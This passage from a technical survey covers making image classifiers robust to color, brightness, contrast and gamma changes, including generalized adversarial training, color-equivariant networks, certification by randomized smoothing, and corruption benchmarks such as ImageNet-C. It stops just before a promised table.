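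A trainer knows each image's label and can therefore use a separate bound for each class, replacing $\Phi$ in the min-max objective with $\Phi_y$. Tightening the bound for the classes that augmentation harms can lower their accuracy further. When Kirichenko and colleagues stopped cropping the harmed classes, accuracy on the 50 worst affected fell from 53.9 to 43.0 percent. The harm came from cropping other classes. For example, a close crop of a car may show only a wheel, which teaches the network to label wheels as cars, and leaving the wheel photos uncropped doesn't prevent this.

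Kirichenko and colleagues did better by cropping less aggressively for 50 classes whose labels the network had begun wrongly assigning to other images. Accuracy on the harmed classes rose to 56.3 percent, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. By the same reasoning, the trainer should limit the recoloring of daisies to keep a network from calling sunflowers daisies. The researchers tested the remedy only with crops, though, and a worst-case search might need stricter limits than random changes do.

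Setting a separate bound for each class doesn't always help. In a CIFAR-10 experiment from *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021), some classes varied in brightness and others didn't. A model that learned one brightness range for all classes scored 77.3 percent on test images with the same pattern, while one that learned a range for each class scored 73.4 percent. Brightness rarely distinguishes a ship from a frog, so the extra variation probably did no harm.

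Even bounds for whole classes may be too coarse, because flowers of one species can vary in color. Kim and colleagues built a network that computes a hue range for each image. On Flowers-102 it scored 69.4 percent, compared with 68.0 for a network that treated three evenly spaced hues alike for every image, and 64.6 for an ordinary one. They measured confidence under hue shifts for selected flowers, but not accuracy under worst-case shifts. Searching for those shifts could be a harder test than usual, because recoloring an image can also change the range the network computes from it.

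### Color-equivariant networks

Kim and colleagues' network builds on color-equivariant convolutions, which Lengyel and colleagues introduced. A network is invariant to hue shifts if its output stays the same when the hue changes. It is equivariant if the output changes in a predictable way:

$$F(T_g x) = F(x) \quad \text{(invariant)}, \qquad F(T_g x) = T'_g F(x) \quad \text{(equivariant)}$$

Here $T_g$ shifts the hue of image $x$ by an angle $g$, and $T'_g$ is the matching change to the output.

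The first layer of an ordinary network compares small patches of the image with learned patterns called filters. Lengyel and colleagues use each filter in three versions, with hues a third of the hue circle apart. A filter for red discs comes with versions for green and blue discs. Suppose a red apple produces responses of (9, 1, 0) from the red, green and blue versions. Shifting the photo's hue from red to green moves the responses by one place, to (0, 9, 1). Later layers preserve this order.

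If the network keeps the order of the responses, it can tell red apples from green ones and still apply what it learned about the shape of one to the other. On the 30 classes of colored digits, this version scored 91.4 percent, 20 points more than the ordinary network, and gained most on the classes with few examples. The version that scored 29.4 percent instead takes the largest response at the end, so both apples give 9 and the network becomes invariant to the three hues.

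Equivariant networks are therefore still subject to the limit on robust accuracy. Lengyel and colleagues end their networks for photographs with the invariant step, and when they removed it on Flowers-102, the network became as sensitive to hue shifts as an ordinary one. With the step, the network can still use relations between colors, such as a yellow center in purple petals.

The table gives accuracy in percent on unchanged photos and averaged over hue shifts around the circle.

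| Network | Flowers-102, clean | Flowers-102, shifted | Cars, clean | Cars, shifted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 13.4 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Ordinary, jitter | 68.8 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Equivariant | 68.2 | 33.3 | 76.2 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| Equivariant, jitter | 74.2 | 73.9 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 64.5 |
| Equivariant in early layers only, jitter | 71.7 | 71.4 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.4 | 68.7 |
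| Color-invariant first layer, jitter | 75.1 | 75.7 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 65.0 |

Equivariance alone protects mainly against shifts near the three built-in hues, and adding jitter extends that protection to the angles between them. On Flowers-102, the two together beat jitter alone by more than five points. The color information that equivariance preserves may not explain this gain, because the network in the last row did slightly better still, and its first layer replaces the colors with a quantity designed to stay constant when the lighting changes. Color may matter less on this dataset than people assume, at least for networks of this size.

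Lengyel and colleagues rotate the filters in RGB. At angles that aren't multiples of 120 degrees, this can produce colors outside the valid range, and clipping them makes the equivariance inexact. Yang and colleagues shift the hue of the input image instead, which reduced the equivariance error more than a thousandfold. With four hues, their network lowered the classification error from 25.4 to 20.4 percent on Stanford Cars and from 31.5 to 27.4 percent on Oxford Pets, a larger reduction than color jitter achieved on either dataset. But it raised the error from 32.0 to 34.7 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 18.6 to 20.7 percent on STL-10, another set of everyday objects.

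Because of the extra filters, Lengyel and colleagues' fully equivariant network also needs almost three times as many multiplications per image as an ordinary network with about the same number of weights. Its layers are narrower, which may explain why it loses accuracy where sharing shapes across hues doesn't help.

### Estimating the light

A classifier that must use color can try to estimate the color of the light and correct for it, as a camera's white balance does. For example, suppose a yellow fruit has linear RGB intensities of (0.70, 0.60, 0.10). The evening light from the gray-wall example changes these to (0.91, 0.60, 0.06), the color of a more orange fruit in white light. A gray plate beside the fruit lets the classifier tell the two cases apart. The plate's three intensities would be equal in white light, but here their ratio is 1.3 to 1 to 0.6. Dividing the fruit's intensities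 by these numbers gives the original yellow.

Estimating the light avoids the label conflict because the two situations differ elsewhere in the picture. It fails when the picture contains no clue to the light, as with the signal against a black sky. It also fails against artificial changes. A hue offset doesn't alter gray, so the plate would show no sign of the change. A functional attack could tint the plate but not the fruit, and the correction would then give the fruit a false color. Light estimation is therefore better suited to classifiers that face changes from real lamps and cameras than to those that face deliberately edited photos.

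### Separating lost color from the cost of adversarial training

Training on worst-case recolorings can lower a network's clean accuracy for reasons other than lost color information. Adversarial training also takes up capacity and makes the data harder to fit, even when every label stays correct.

Laidlaw and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results give a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost because training removes color information. ReColorAdv training lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points for networks given color images and by 2.5 points for networks given only grayscale images. The grayscale networks had no color information to lose, so their drop must come from something else. That leaves about one point for lost color information, which is small enough to be chance. Laidlaw and Feizi also used a narrow bound on color change, and few CIFAR-10 classes differ only in color.

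The answer could be quite different for flowers or fruit. Lengyel, Kim, Yang, Xiao and their colleagues used random color changes or built-in symmetries rather than worst-case training, so we can't tell from their results how large either loss would be. A trainer could find out by merging the classes that recoloring can turn into one another, such as ripe and unripe tomatoes, and measuring how much worst-case training lowers clean accuracy with the merged labels and with the original ones. The merged task has no label conflicts, so any remaining loss has another cause. If the loss largely disappears, the bound on color change was too wide for the original labels.

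## Running the training: brightness, contrast, gamma and combinations

A trainer who has chosen the bounds still has to search several kinds of change together, because a picture can be too dark, too flat and off in hue all at once. Hsiung and colleagues designed generalized adversarial training (GAT) for such combinations. It covers six kinds of change, each with its own interval:

| Change | Parameter | Interval |
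|---|---|---|
| Hue | Offset to every hue | Full circle |
| Saturation | Factor | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Offset to every RGB value, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | Factor for every RGB value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | Angle | −10 to 10 degrees |
| Pixel noise | Separate offset for each value | 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet |

Photo editors usually adjust contrast by spreading values out around a middle gray. GAT multiplies the values instead, so its contrast change also alters brightness. A factor of 0.7 takes the gray wall from 124 to 87, about the same effect as halving the light.

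### The recipe

Training runs as follows:

1. Start from a network that already has pixel-norm training.
2. Pick an order for the six changes and use it for the whole batch.
3. Give the first change a random starting value and adjust it with seven gradient steps to raise the loss.
4. Apply the result to the image, go on to the next change, and continue through all six.
5. Update the weights using the final image and its original label.

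For a change with parameter $\delta_k$ and interval $[a_k, b_k]$, each gradient step is

$$\delta_k \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[a_k,\,b_k]}\!\left(\delta_k + \eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_k}\right), \qquad \eta_k = \frac{2.5\,(b_k - a_k)}{2T}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $T$ the number of steps. Only the sign of the slope counts, so all steps have the same length. For brightness in training, that length is 0.071, or 18 steps on the 255-step scale. If the search starts at an offset of 0.05 and the loss rises with brightness, the offset goes to 0.12, then 0.19, then 0.2, where it stays.

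Seven steps can cross the whole interval, but the search only follows the local slope of the loss. If the network fails on very dark versions of an image and the loss also rises slightly toward the bright end, a search that starts at 0.05 moves toward the bright end and misses the failure. Testing both ends of the interval would catch this failure and takes two forward passes.

Training a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 took 16 hours on eight V100 GPUs. Training it on ImageNet took about three days on 64 V100s, or roughly 4,600 GPU-hours.

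### The order of the changes

The order of the brightness and contrast changes matters because pixel values can't go below 0 or above 255. Suppose the attacker lowers brightness by 0.2, which is 51 steps, and multiplies by a contrast factor of 0.7. A shadow pixel of 70 becomes 19 and then 13 if the brightness change comes first. If the contrast change comes first, it becomes 49 and then 0, which is black. Applying contrast first turns all values up to about 73 black, compared with 51 when brightness comes first, so more shadow detail disappears.

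Six changes can be applied in 720 orders. To avoid trying them all, Hsiung and colleagues keep a table of weights, with one row for each position in the order and one column for each change. At each position they blend the results of all the changes according to the weights, so that they can differentiate the loss with respect to the weights. They move the weights in the direction that raises the loss, rescale the table so that every row and column sums to 1, and read the best order from the table.

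Learning the order in which to apply the changes, instead of choosing it at random, made the attack much stronger. With the five changes other than pixel noise, a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 had 59.7 percent accuracy under random orders and 44.2 percent under learned ones. The learned-order attack gets up to five rounds per image, so if the random-order attack got fewer, some of the difference comes from the extra rounds.

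Learned orders mattered less in training. Under the five changes, networks trained with random orders scored 66.0 percent, and those trained with learned orders scored 66.6 percent. Adding pixel noise widened the gap to 3 points, with scores of 18.8 and 21.8 percent, but learning the orders raised the training time from 16 to 28 hours. A sensible compromise is to train with random orders and test with learned ones, as Hsiung and colleagues did on ImageNet.

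### One change at a time, and all at once

The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet50 networks. "Five combined" means hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation in a learned order. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four pixel-level attacks. GAT here means training with random orders.

| Network | Clean | Hue | Brightness | Contrast | Rotation | Five combined | Pixel noise |
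|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.2 | 81.8 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 88.1 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-norm | 87.0 | 70.8 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 21.3 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-10, GAT | 82.3 | 81.2 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 78.3 | 66.0 | 38.7 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.1 | 50.9 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 68.2 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, pixel-norm | 62.4 | 38.1 | 53.6 | 55.9 | 51.0 | 9.0 | 28.9 |
| ImageNet, GAT | 60.0 | 51.0 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 56.5 | 38.9 | 20.9 |

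GAT did no better than standard training against any single change of color or light, and tied with it only on ImageNet hue shifts. The worst brightness offset lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only 3.1 points, leaving it 12 points ahead of GAT. Standard training is therefore the better choice for someone who expects only moderate brightness changes.

GAT's advantage appears when changes are combined. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added them one at a time. Under hue and saturation together, GAT led the standard network by 2.4 points, 48.2 to 45.8. Adding rotation widened the lead to 11 points, then brightness to 16 and contrast to 18. Adding rotation lowered the standard network's accuracy by 12.4 points, more than adding brightness and contrast did together. None of their combinations includes all four color changes without rotation, so the 38.9 percent doesn't measure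 robustness to color alone.

Pixel-norm training made networks more sensitive to brightness and contrast. On CIFAR-10, the worst brightness offset lowered the pixel-norm network's accuracy by 10 points, compared with 3.1 for the standard network. Three larger networks with different kinds of pixel-norm training lost 15 to 17 points.

Most of the loss in clean accuracy on ImageNet also comes from pixel-norm training. GAT scores 16.1 points below the standard network, and the pixel-norm network already scores 13.7 points below the standard one. A version of GAT without pixel noise might lose much less clean accuracy, but Hsiung and colleagues don't report one.

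### Did the search beat random changes?

Hsiung and colleagues also trained networks on randomly changed images, using the larger WideResNet-34 architecture. Under the five combined changes, GAT's accuracy was 67.8 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for the best network trained on random changes and 8.1 percent for a network with only pixel-norm training. Random changes therefore gave about two-thirds of GAT's improvement over pixel-norm training.

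The remaining 20 points may not all come from the worst-case search, because the two training runs differed in other ways:

- The random changes came from a set of images prepared in advance, which gives a network far less variety than new draws in every epoch.
- The network trained on random changes used the TRADES loss, while GAT used the ordinary loss on the changed image. When Hsiung and colleagues tried both losses within GAT, the ordinary one gave higher robust accuracy.
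- GAT added pixel noise after searching for harmful color changes, or between them. The other network met pixel noise only on images whose color changes were random.

Accuracy differed about as much between starting networks as between training with and without the search. When Hsiung and colleagues trained on the same random images but started from a standard network, accuracy under the five changes was 28.5 percent, 19 points lower than when they started from the pixel-norm network. Because other choices had such large effects, the experiment doesn't show how much the search contributed.

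### The price in pixel-norm robustness

GAT includes pixel noise in its training, but its networks are less robust to pixel noise than networks trained on pixel noise alone. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was 10.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8 points lower on ImageNet. Training with a learned order of attacks reduced the CIFAR-10 gap to 7.3 points.

Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, offer a partial explanation. Let $g$ be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Pixel noise does little harm if $g$ is short. A color change moves an image in only a few directions, and to a first approximation it does no harm if $g$ is perpendicular to them. But the network must also respond to whatever distinguishes the classes. Xie and colleagues express this as $g \cdot u \ge C$, where $u$ is a direction that matters for the task and $C$ the response required. In ordinary Euclidean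 distance, the shortest possible $g$ has length

$$\frac{C}{\lVert u \rVert} \ \text{ without color robustness}, \qquad \frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}(u, V)} \ \text{ with it}$$

where $V$ contains the color directions and $\mathrm{dist}(u,V)$ is the length of the part of $u$ perpendicular to them.

Suppose an image has two pixel values and color changes move only the first. If $u = (3, 4)$ and $C = 10$, the shortest $g$ is $(1.2, 1.6)$, with length 2. Its first entry isn't zero, so the network is sensitive to color. Removing that sensitivity requires $g = (0, 2.5)$, which has length 2.5, so pixel noise does 25 percent more damage.

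The argument proves that a conflict exists whenever $u$ lies partly in the color directions, but the conflict may be tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if $u$ pointed in a random direction, five color directions would make $g$ less than 0.1 percent longer. Real classes differ in color and brightness, so $u$ probably overlaps more with $V$ than a random direction would, but the theorem doesn't determine how much. Limited network capacity could explain the trade-off just as well.

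The trade-off can be severe. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100 against two pixel-level attacks and five color attacks together. With RAMP, an earlier method for such training, accuracy was 25.5 percent under pixel noise and 2.9 percent under ACE, the attack that optimizes filter curves. With MNG, another earlier method, accuracy was 4.7 percent under pixel noise and 30.3 percent under ACE.

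Their own method, TaFD, first predicts the kind of attack from the frequencies in the image, since pixel noise is mostly fine detail and color changes are mostly broad. It then sends the image through one of six sets of filters. This gave 13.6 percent under pixel noise and 37.4 percent under ACE. That is a better balance, but the pixel-noise result is still far below the 25.5 percent from training on pixel noise alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, with the same type of network, MNG had the higher average. Xie and colleagues didn't test GAT.

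Their results also show that a network can learn to withstand ACE. On CIFAR-10, training on the average of the losses from all seven attacks gave 61.6 percent accuracy under ACE and 93.7 percent on clean images. But the color attacks used the same ten-step search in training and testing, so a longer search might find more failures.

### Gamma

GAT has no gamma change, although gamma correction is one of the most common adjustments in image processing. It raises every RGB value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the same power:

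$$G_\gamma(x) = x^\gamma$$

Gamma leaves black and white unchanged and makes everything between them darker if $\gamma$ is above 1 or lighter if it is below. For example, a red pixel of (200, 40, 40) is (0.784, 0.157, 0.157) on a 0-to-1 scale and has an HSV saturation of 0.80. With $\gamma = 2$, it becomes (0.615, 0.025, 0.025), or (157, 6, 6), a darker and more vivid red with a saturation of 0.96. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it becomes (226, 101, 101), a paler red with a saturation of 0.55. A gamma attack therefore changes color as well as brightness.

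Applying two gamma corrections in a row multiplies their powers, since $(x^\gamma)^\beta = x^{\gamma\beta}$. A natural interval therefore runs from a number to its reciprocal, such as 0.75 to 1.33, and the search should take equal steps in $\log\gamma$. The two ends are still not equally harmful, because large powers make different images more alike and so harder to tell apart. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021) gives the example of a middle gray of 0.5. A power of 10 takes it to 0.001, almost black, but a power of 0.1 takes it only to 0.933.

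Gamma correction has only one parameter, so a tester can sweep it. Muravev and Petiushko moved gamma outward from 1, mostly in steps of 0.01, until the network made a mistake. They trained their networks on random gamma changes but didn't try worst-case training.

### Certificates

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that no change within the interval can alter the network's prediction for a given image.

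Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, obtain certificates by turning the color change into extra network layers. These layers take the change's parameter as their input and produce the changed image, which goes on to the classifier. Existing tools for pixel-norm bounds can then check all values of the parameter at once. The tools need simple building blocks, such as $r(z) = \max(z, 0)$, and many color changes have that form. On a hue scale from 0 to 6, for example, the red value of a fully vivid color is

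$$1 + r(h-2) + r(h-4) - r(h-1) - r(h-5)$$

Yellow has hue 1 and green has hue 2. Halfway between them, at 1.5, the formula correctly gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Brightness, contrast, saturation and lightness work in a similar way.

The limits that the tools calculate on the classifier's scores become looser as the interval gets wider. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore split the interval and checked each piece, which made the certified range two to four times as wide. Even without splitting, the range was 100 to 1,000 times as wide as when they treated the color change as independent pixel changes. They tested fairly small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

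Randomized smoothing works with larger networks. It classifies many randomly changed copies of an image and returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of the copies only slightly, so a label with a large enough majority remains the most common.

For gamma, Muravev and Petiushko draw the random power $\beta$ from a Rayleigh distribution with a median of 1, so the chance that $\beta$ exceeds $z$ is $2^{-z^2}$. Suppose the network labels 90 percent of the copies correctly. If an attacker raises gamma, the worst case for the network is that all the errors occur at powers above 1.82, because $2^{-1.82^2}$ is about 0.1. An attack with power $\gamma$ multiplies every draw by $\gamma$, so the median becomes $\gamma$ and the errors reach half of the copies only when $\gamma$ reaches 1.82. The same reasoning for low powers gives 0.39, so the prediction can't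 change for any gamma between 0.39 and 1.82.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) extended smoothing to combinations of changes and compared its method with earlier ones, including transformation-specific smoothing (TSS). The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photos for which a ResNet50 had a certified correct answer. A dash means the comparison has no figure.

| Change | Korzh and colleagues | TSS | Muravev and Petiushko's method |
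|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±0.4 | 69 | 68 | – |
| Contrast, 0.6 to 1.4 | 68 | – | 68 |
| Gamma, 0.5 to 1 | 66 | – | 61 |
| Contrast and brightness, same intervals | 62 | 59 | – |
| Gamma 0.8 to 1.4, contrast 0.6 to 2 | 62 | – | – |
| Contrast 0.8 to 1.2, brightness ±0.2, shifts of up to 15 pixels | 6 | – | – |

Each figure is the lowest certified accuracy at any one setting in the interval, so the share of photos certified at every setting could be a little lower.

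For contrast and brightness together, 62 percent is higher than GAT's clean accuracy of 60.0 percent, and the intervals are wider than GAT's. Korzh and colleagues achieved this by training on random changes for two epochs, which took at most 18 hours on a single V100. The comparison favors smoothing, since GAT also has to handle hue, rotation and pixel noise, and smoothing needs 1,000 copies of every photo. Still, it suggests that adversarial training isn't needed for brightness and contrast alone. Adding small shifts in position lowered the figure from 62 percent to 6, partly because the correct label often no longer had a majority among the copies.

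This comparison didn't include hue, but smoothing is especially simple for hue shifts. If the random offsets are spread evenly over the whole hue circle, a hue shift doesn't change their distribution, so the smoothed prediction can't change either. The certificate then covers every hue shift, but the smoothed network can't distinguish classes that differ only by a hue shift.

### Clipping and rounding

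These certificates assume that two changes in a row are equivalent to a single one, which isn't true of ordinary image files because they clip pixel values. A contrast factor of 1.4 followed by a brightness offset of 0.4 pushes every value above 109 (out of 255) past white. A saved image stores all those pixels as white, losing detail that the network could recover from the unclipped values.

In *CC-Cert* (2021), a standard CIFAR-10 network kept 58.4 percent accuracy under brightness changes of up to 40 percent and 91.6 percent under contrast changes of that size, but it misclassified every image when the two were combined. Clipping may help explain this result. The paper's certificates limit the chance that a random change causes an error, but they don't rule out errors in the worst case.

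Changing gamma never pushes a pixel value out of range, but rounding still loses information. With $\gamma = 2$, the values 38, 39 and 40 all become 6, and no later correction can separate them. Muravev and Petiushko handled this by adding a second round of smoothing with pixel noise. Without rounding, their method certified 81 percent of CIFAR-10 images for gamma between 0.154 and 2.44. With rounding, it certified 13 to 20 percent, depending on the permitted error rate, for the narrower interval from 0.71 to 1.33. The network now also had to tolerate noise, and the extra noisy copies limited the method to 40 gamma samples per image instead of 1,000.

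When a single parameter changes and the classifier receives ordinary 8-bit images, a simpler solution is to check every possible version of an image, because rounding leaves only a limited number. Brightness offsets between −0.2 and 0.2 can produce 103 versions, one for each whole step from −51 to 51. Contrast factors between 0.7 and 1.3 produce at most about 17,000, and gamma between 0.71 and 1.33 at most about 10,000. Classifying all of them gives an exact answer for any network, without smoothing or assumptions about clipping. Combinations of changes soon produce too many versions to check.

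Certification also doesn't make a network more robust by itself. In Muravev and Petiushko's gamma sweeps, a network trained on random gamma changes was about as robust without smoothing as with it.

### Signs of a failed run

Hsiung and colleagues found GAT unstable when they trained from scratch. Most networks trained this way had lower clean accuracy than those that started from a pixel-norm network, so clean accuracy after each epoch gives an early warning of instability. It is best measured on separate validation images. Hsiung and colleagues used test accuracy to choose which version of each network to keep, which may slightly inflate their reported results.

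A weak search is harder to notice because it makes the results look better. When Hsiung and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of the five-change attack at the same time instead of one after another, the pixel-norm network on CIFAR-10 appeared to have about 47 percent accuracy, although its accuracy was at most 21.3 percent according to the usual version of the attack. Large differences between repeated tests, like those under the hue attack, are another sign of a weak search.

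The attack can also undo a misclassification it has already caused. When Hsiung and colleagues let the attack continue after the network's first mistake, its success rate fell by about two percentage points, presumably because later steps made the network classify some images correctly again. A tester should count an image as a failure if the network misclassifies any version produced during the attack.

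Comparison with standard training reveals intervals that are too narrow. If a standard network loses only three points under the worst brightness offset, a high score under that attack is weak evidence that the training helped. GAT's contrast factors correspond to roughly 0.5 to 1.8 times the original light, a small range for a camera without good automatic exposure. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* uses random contrast factors from 0.1 to 1.9, an interval three times as wide as GAT's.

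A trainer can also learn the range from photographs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a network that learned to make dark photos of traffic signs resemble bright ones. Classifiers trained with its help did 10 to 20 percent better than the baselines on real bright photos. This method requires photos taken in bright conditions, but not bright and dark photos of the same sign.

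## Testing on brightness, contrast and saturation benchmarks

Robust accuracy measures how well a network classifies images under the kinds of change used in its training. To test whether the training also helps with other changes, researchers usually use a corruption benchmark, a set of test images with fixed changes that were not chosen to fool a particular network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the two best-known ones. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet's validation photos at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.

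Only two of the 15 corruptions, brightness and contrast, are mainly changes of light or color. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists saturation among CIFAR-10-C's 19 corruptions, but on ImageNet-C it is one of four extras meant for validation. Neither benchmark has a hue shift. The usual average over 15 corruptions is therefore a poor measure of robustness to color changes. A training method that gained 15 points on both brightness and contrast and nothing elsewhere would raise the average by only two points.

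Many papers report a corruption error instead of accuracy. It adds up a network's error rates $E_s$ over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

For contrast, a standard ResNet-50 has an average error of 60.9 percent and AlexNet has 85.3 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 71 percent. For brightness, the errors are 32.0 and 56.5 percent, so the corruption error is 57 percent. The division makes easy and hard corruptions count about equally, but the result no longer shows how often the network is wrong.

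### The formulas and severities

The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of the benchmark's code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three changes are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{brightness:} \quad & v' = \mathrm{clip}(v + b,\, 0,\, 1) \\
\text{contrast:} \quad & x' = \mathrm{clip}(k\,(x - m) + m,\, 0,\, 1) \\
\text{saturation:} \quad & s' = \mathrm{clip}(a\,s + d,\, 0,\, 1)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $v$ and $s$ are the HSV value and saturation of a pixel, $x$ is one of its RGB values, and $m$ is the mean of that color channel over the whole image. The table lists the settings next to the intervals that generalized adversarial training (GAT) uses.

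| Change | Benchmark | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | GAT interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, $b$ | ImageNet-C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Brightness, $b$ | CIFAR-10-C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast, $k$ | ImageNet-C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Contrast, $k$ | CIFAR-10-C | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
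| Saturation, $a\,s + d$ | ImageNet-C | $0.3s$ | $0.1s$ | $2s$ | $5s + 0.1$ | $20s + 0.2$ | $0.7s$ to $1.3s$ |
| Saturation, $a\,s + d$ | CIFAR-10-C | $0.3s$ | $0.1s$ | $1.5s$ | $2s + 0.1$ | $2.5s + 0.2$ | $0.7s$ to $1.3s$ |

Most of these settings lie outside GAT's intervals. On ImageNet-C, only the two mildest brightness settings fall within them. On CIFAR-10-C, four brightness settings and one contrast setting do. No saturation setting falls within them on either benchmark.

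The brightness corruption only makes images brighter, so a good score is not evidence that a network can handle dusk or underexposure. Similarly, the contrast corruption only lowers contrast. The saturation corruption works in both directions, but its levels don't follow a single order of severity. Levels 1 and 2 reduce saturation, level 2 almost to grayscale, and levels 3 to 5 increase it.

The benchmark and GAT also use different formulas for changes with the same name. GAT brightens an image by adding the same offset to all three RGB values, which makes colors paler. The benchmark raises only the HSV value, which multiplies all three RGB values by the same factor and keeps the saturation unchanged. With an offset of 0.2, a red pixel of (200, 40, 40) becomes (251, 91, 91) in GAT and (251, 50, 50) in the benchmark. The two changes are identical for gray pixels.

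Because the ImageNet-C brightness corruption keeps saturation fixed, it can turn dark pixels into vivid colors. A pixel of (2, 0, 0) looks black but counts as fully saturated red, so the highest brightness level turns it into a red of about (130, 0, 0). The saturation corruption tints near-grays, as the color-shift attack does. At level 5, it turns the almost-gray road pixel from the earlier example into a strong red of (130, 53, 53). Some failures on these two tests may therefore come from colored speckle.

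### One doorway, two kinds of contrast

GAT's contrast change multiplies every pixel value by a factor, whereas the benchmark pulls every value toward the image mean. In a photo with a mean of 110, for example, the benchmark darkens a gray wall with a value of 124 and brightens a darker gray door with a value of 60, while GAT's change either darkens both or brightens both.

| Change | Wall | Door | Difference |
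|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 60 | 64 |
| GAT contrast, lowest factor (0.7) | 87 | 42 | 45 |
| CIFAR-10-C contrast, severity 1 | 121 | 73 | 48 |
| ImageNet-C contrast, severity 1 | 116 | 90 | 26 |
| ImageNet-C contrast, severity 5 | 111 | 108 | 3 |
| GAT brightness, highest offset (0.2) | 175 | 111 | 64 |
| ImageNet-C brightness, severity 5 | 252 | 188 | 64 |

GAT's strongest contrast reduction darkens the doorway but leaves the edge between wall and door clearly visible. The benchmark nearly erases that edge while barely changing the average brightness. At severity 5, it shrinks the full range from black to white to about 13 steps on the 255-step scale, and rounding to whole steps removes any finer detail.

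The two are still related, because the benchmark formula can also be written as $k\,x + (1-k)\,m$, a GAT contrast change followed by a GAT brightness change. For severity 1 on CIFAR-10-C and the photo above, the factor $k$ is 0.75 and the offset $(1-k)\,m$ is 0.11, both inside GAT's intervals. Training on combinations of these two changes therefore covers this corruption, at least for images whose average color is gray. Other images need a separate offset for each color channel. From severity 2 upward, the factor is too small for GAT's contrast interval.

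### When the test repeats the training

A high score on a setting inside the training intervals is evidence only that the network can handle changes it was trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted instead to measure how networks handle corruptions that are new to them. Their protocol discourages training on the benchmark's corruptions and asks researchers who do so to disclose it. It allows training with other distortions and with ordinary cropping and mirroring.

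It is difficult to keep training alterations fully separate from test corruptions. AugMix, a popular method that mixes several randomly altered copies of an image, leaves out contrast, color and brightness operations for this reason. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, point out that some overlap may remain, since its operation for reducing the number of color levels produces images that resemble the JPEG corruption. AugMix also keeps two operations that stretch an image's contrast. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39 to 51 percent on the contrast corruption but only from 68 to 69 percent on brightness, so the contrast gain may come partly from overlap.

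Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure overlap directly. They define the robustness $R$ of a network to a corruption as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its clean accuracy. They then train one network on each corruption and test it on the others. Adapted to color training, one direction of their score is

$$\frac{R_{\text{color}} - R_{\text{standard}}}{R_{\text{direct}} - R_{\text{standard}}}$$

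where the subscripts stand for a network trained on the color family, one with standard training, and one trained on the test corruption itself. If $R$ for contrast is 0.60 with standard training, 0.90 with direct training and 0.70 with color training, then color training delivers a third of the possible gain. Laugros and colleagues average this ratio over both directions and count a negative result as zero. For judging color training, it is better to keep the directions apart and the minus signs in. Clean accuracy should stand beside the ratio, because a network that loses accuracy on unchanged images can have a higher $R$ without classifying a single corrupted image better.

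Laugros and colleagues found strong overlap among noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. Improving robustness to one of these tends to improve robustness to the others, so together they dominate the ImageNet-C average. One network trained on noise lowered its corruption error by 21 points on noise, blur and pixelation but by only 5 on the other corruptions, which include brightness, contrast and fog. A model can therefore improve greatly on the average while barely improving on the photometric tests.

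### What training against pixel noise does

Pixel-norm training makes this worse because it can raise the average while lowering the photometric scores. The clearest losses are on ImageNet-C, where Rusak and colleagues compared two publicly known networks with pixel-norm training to standard networks of the same size. The ResNet-152 with pixel-norm training also had extra denoising layers. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the five severities.

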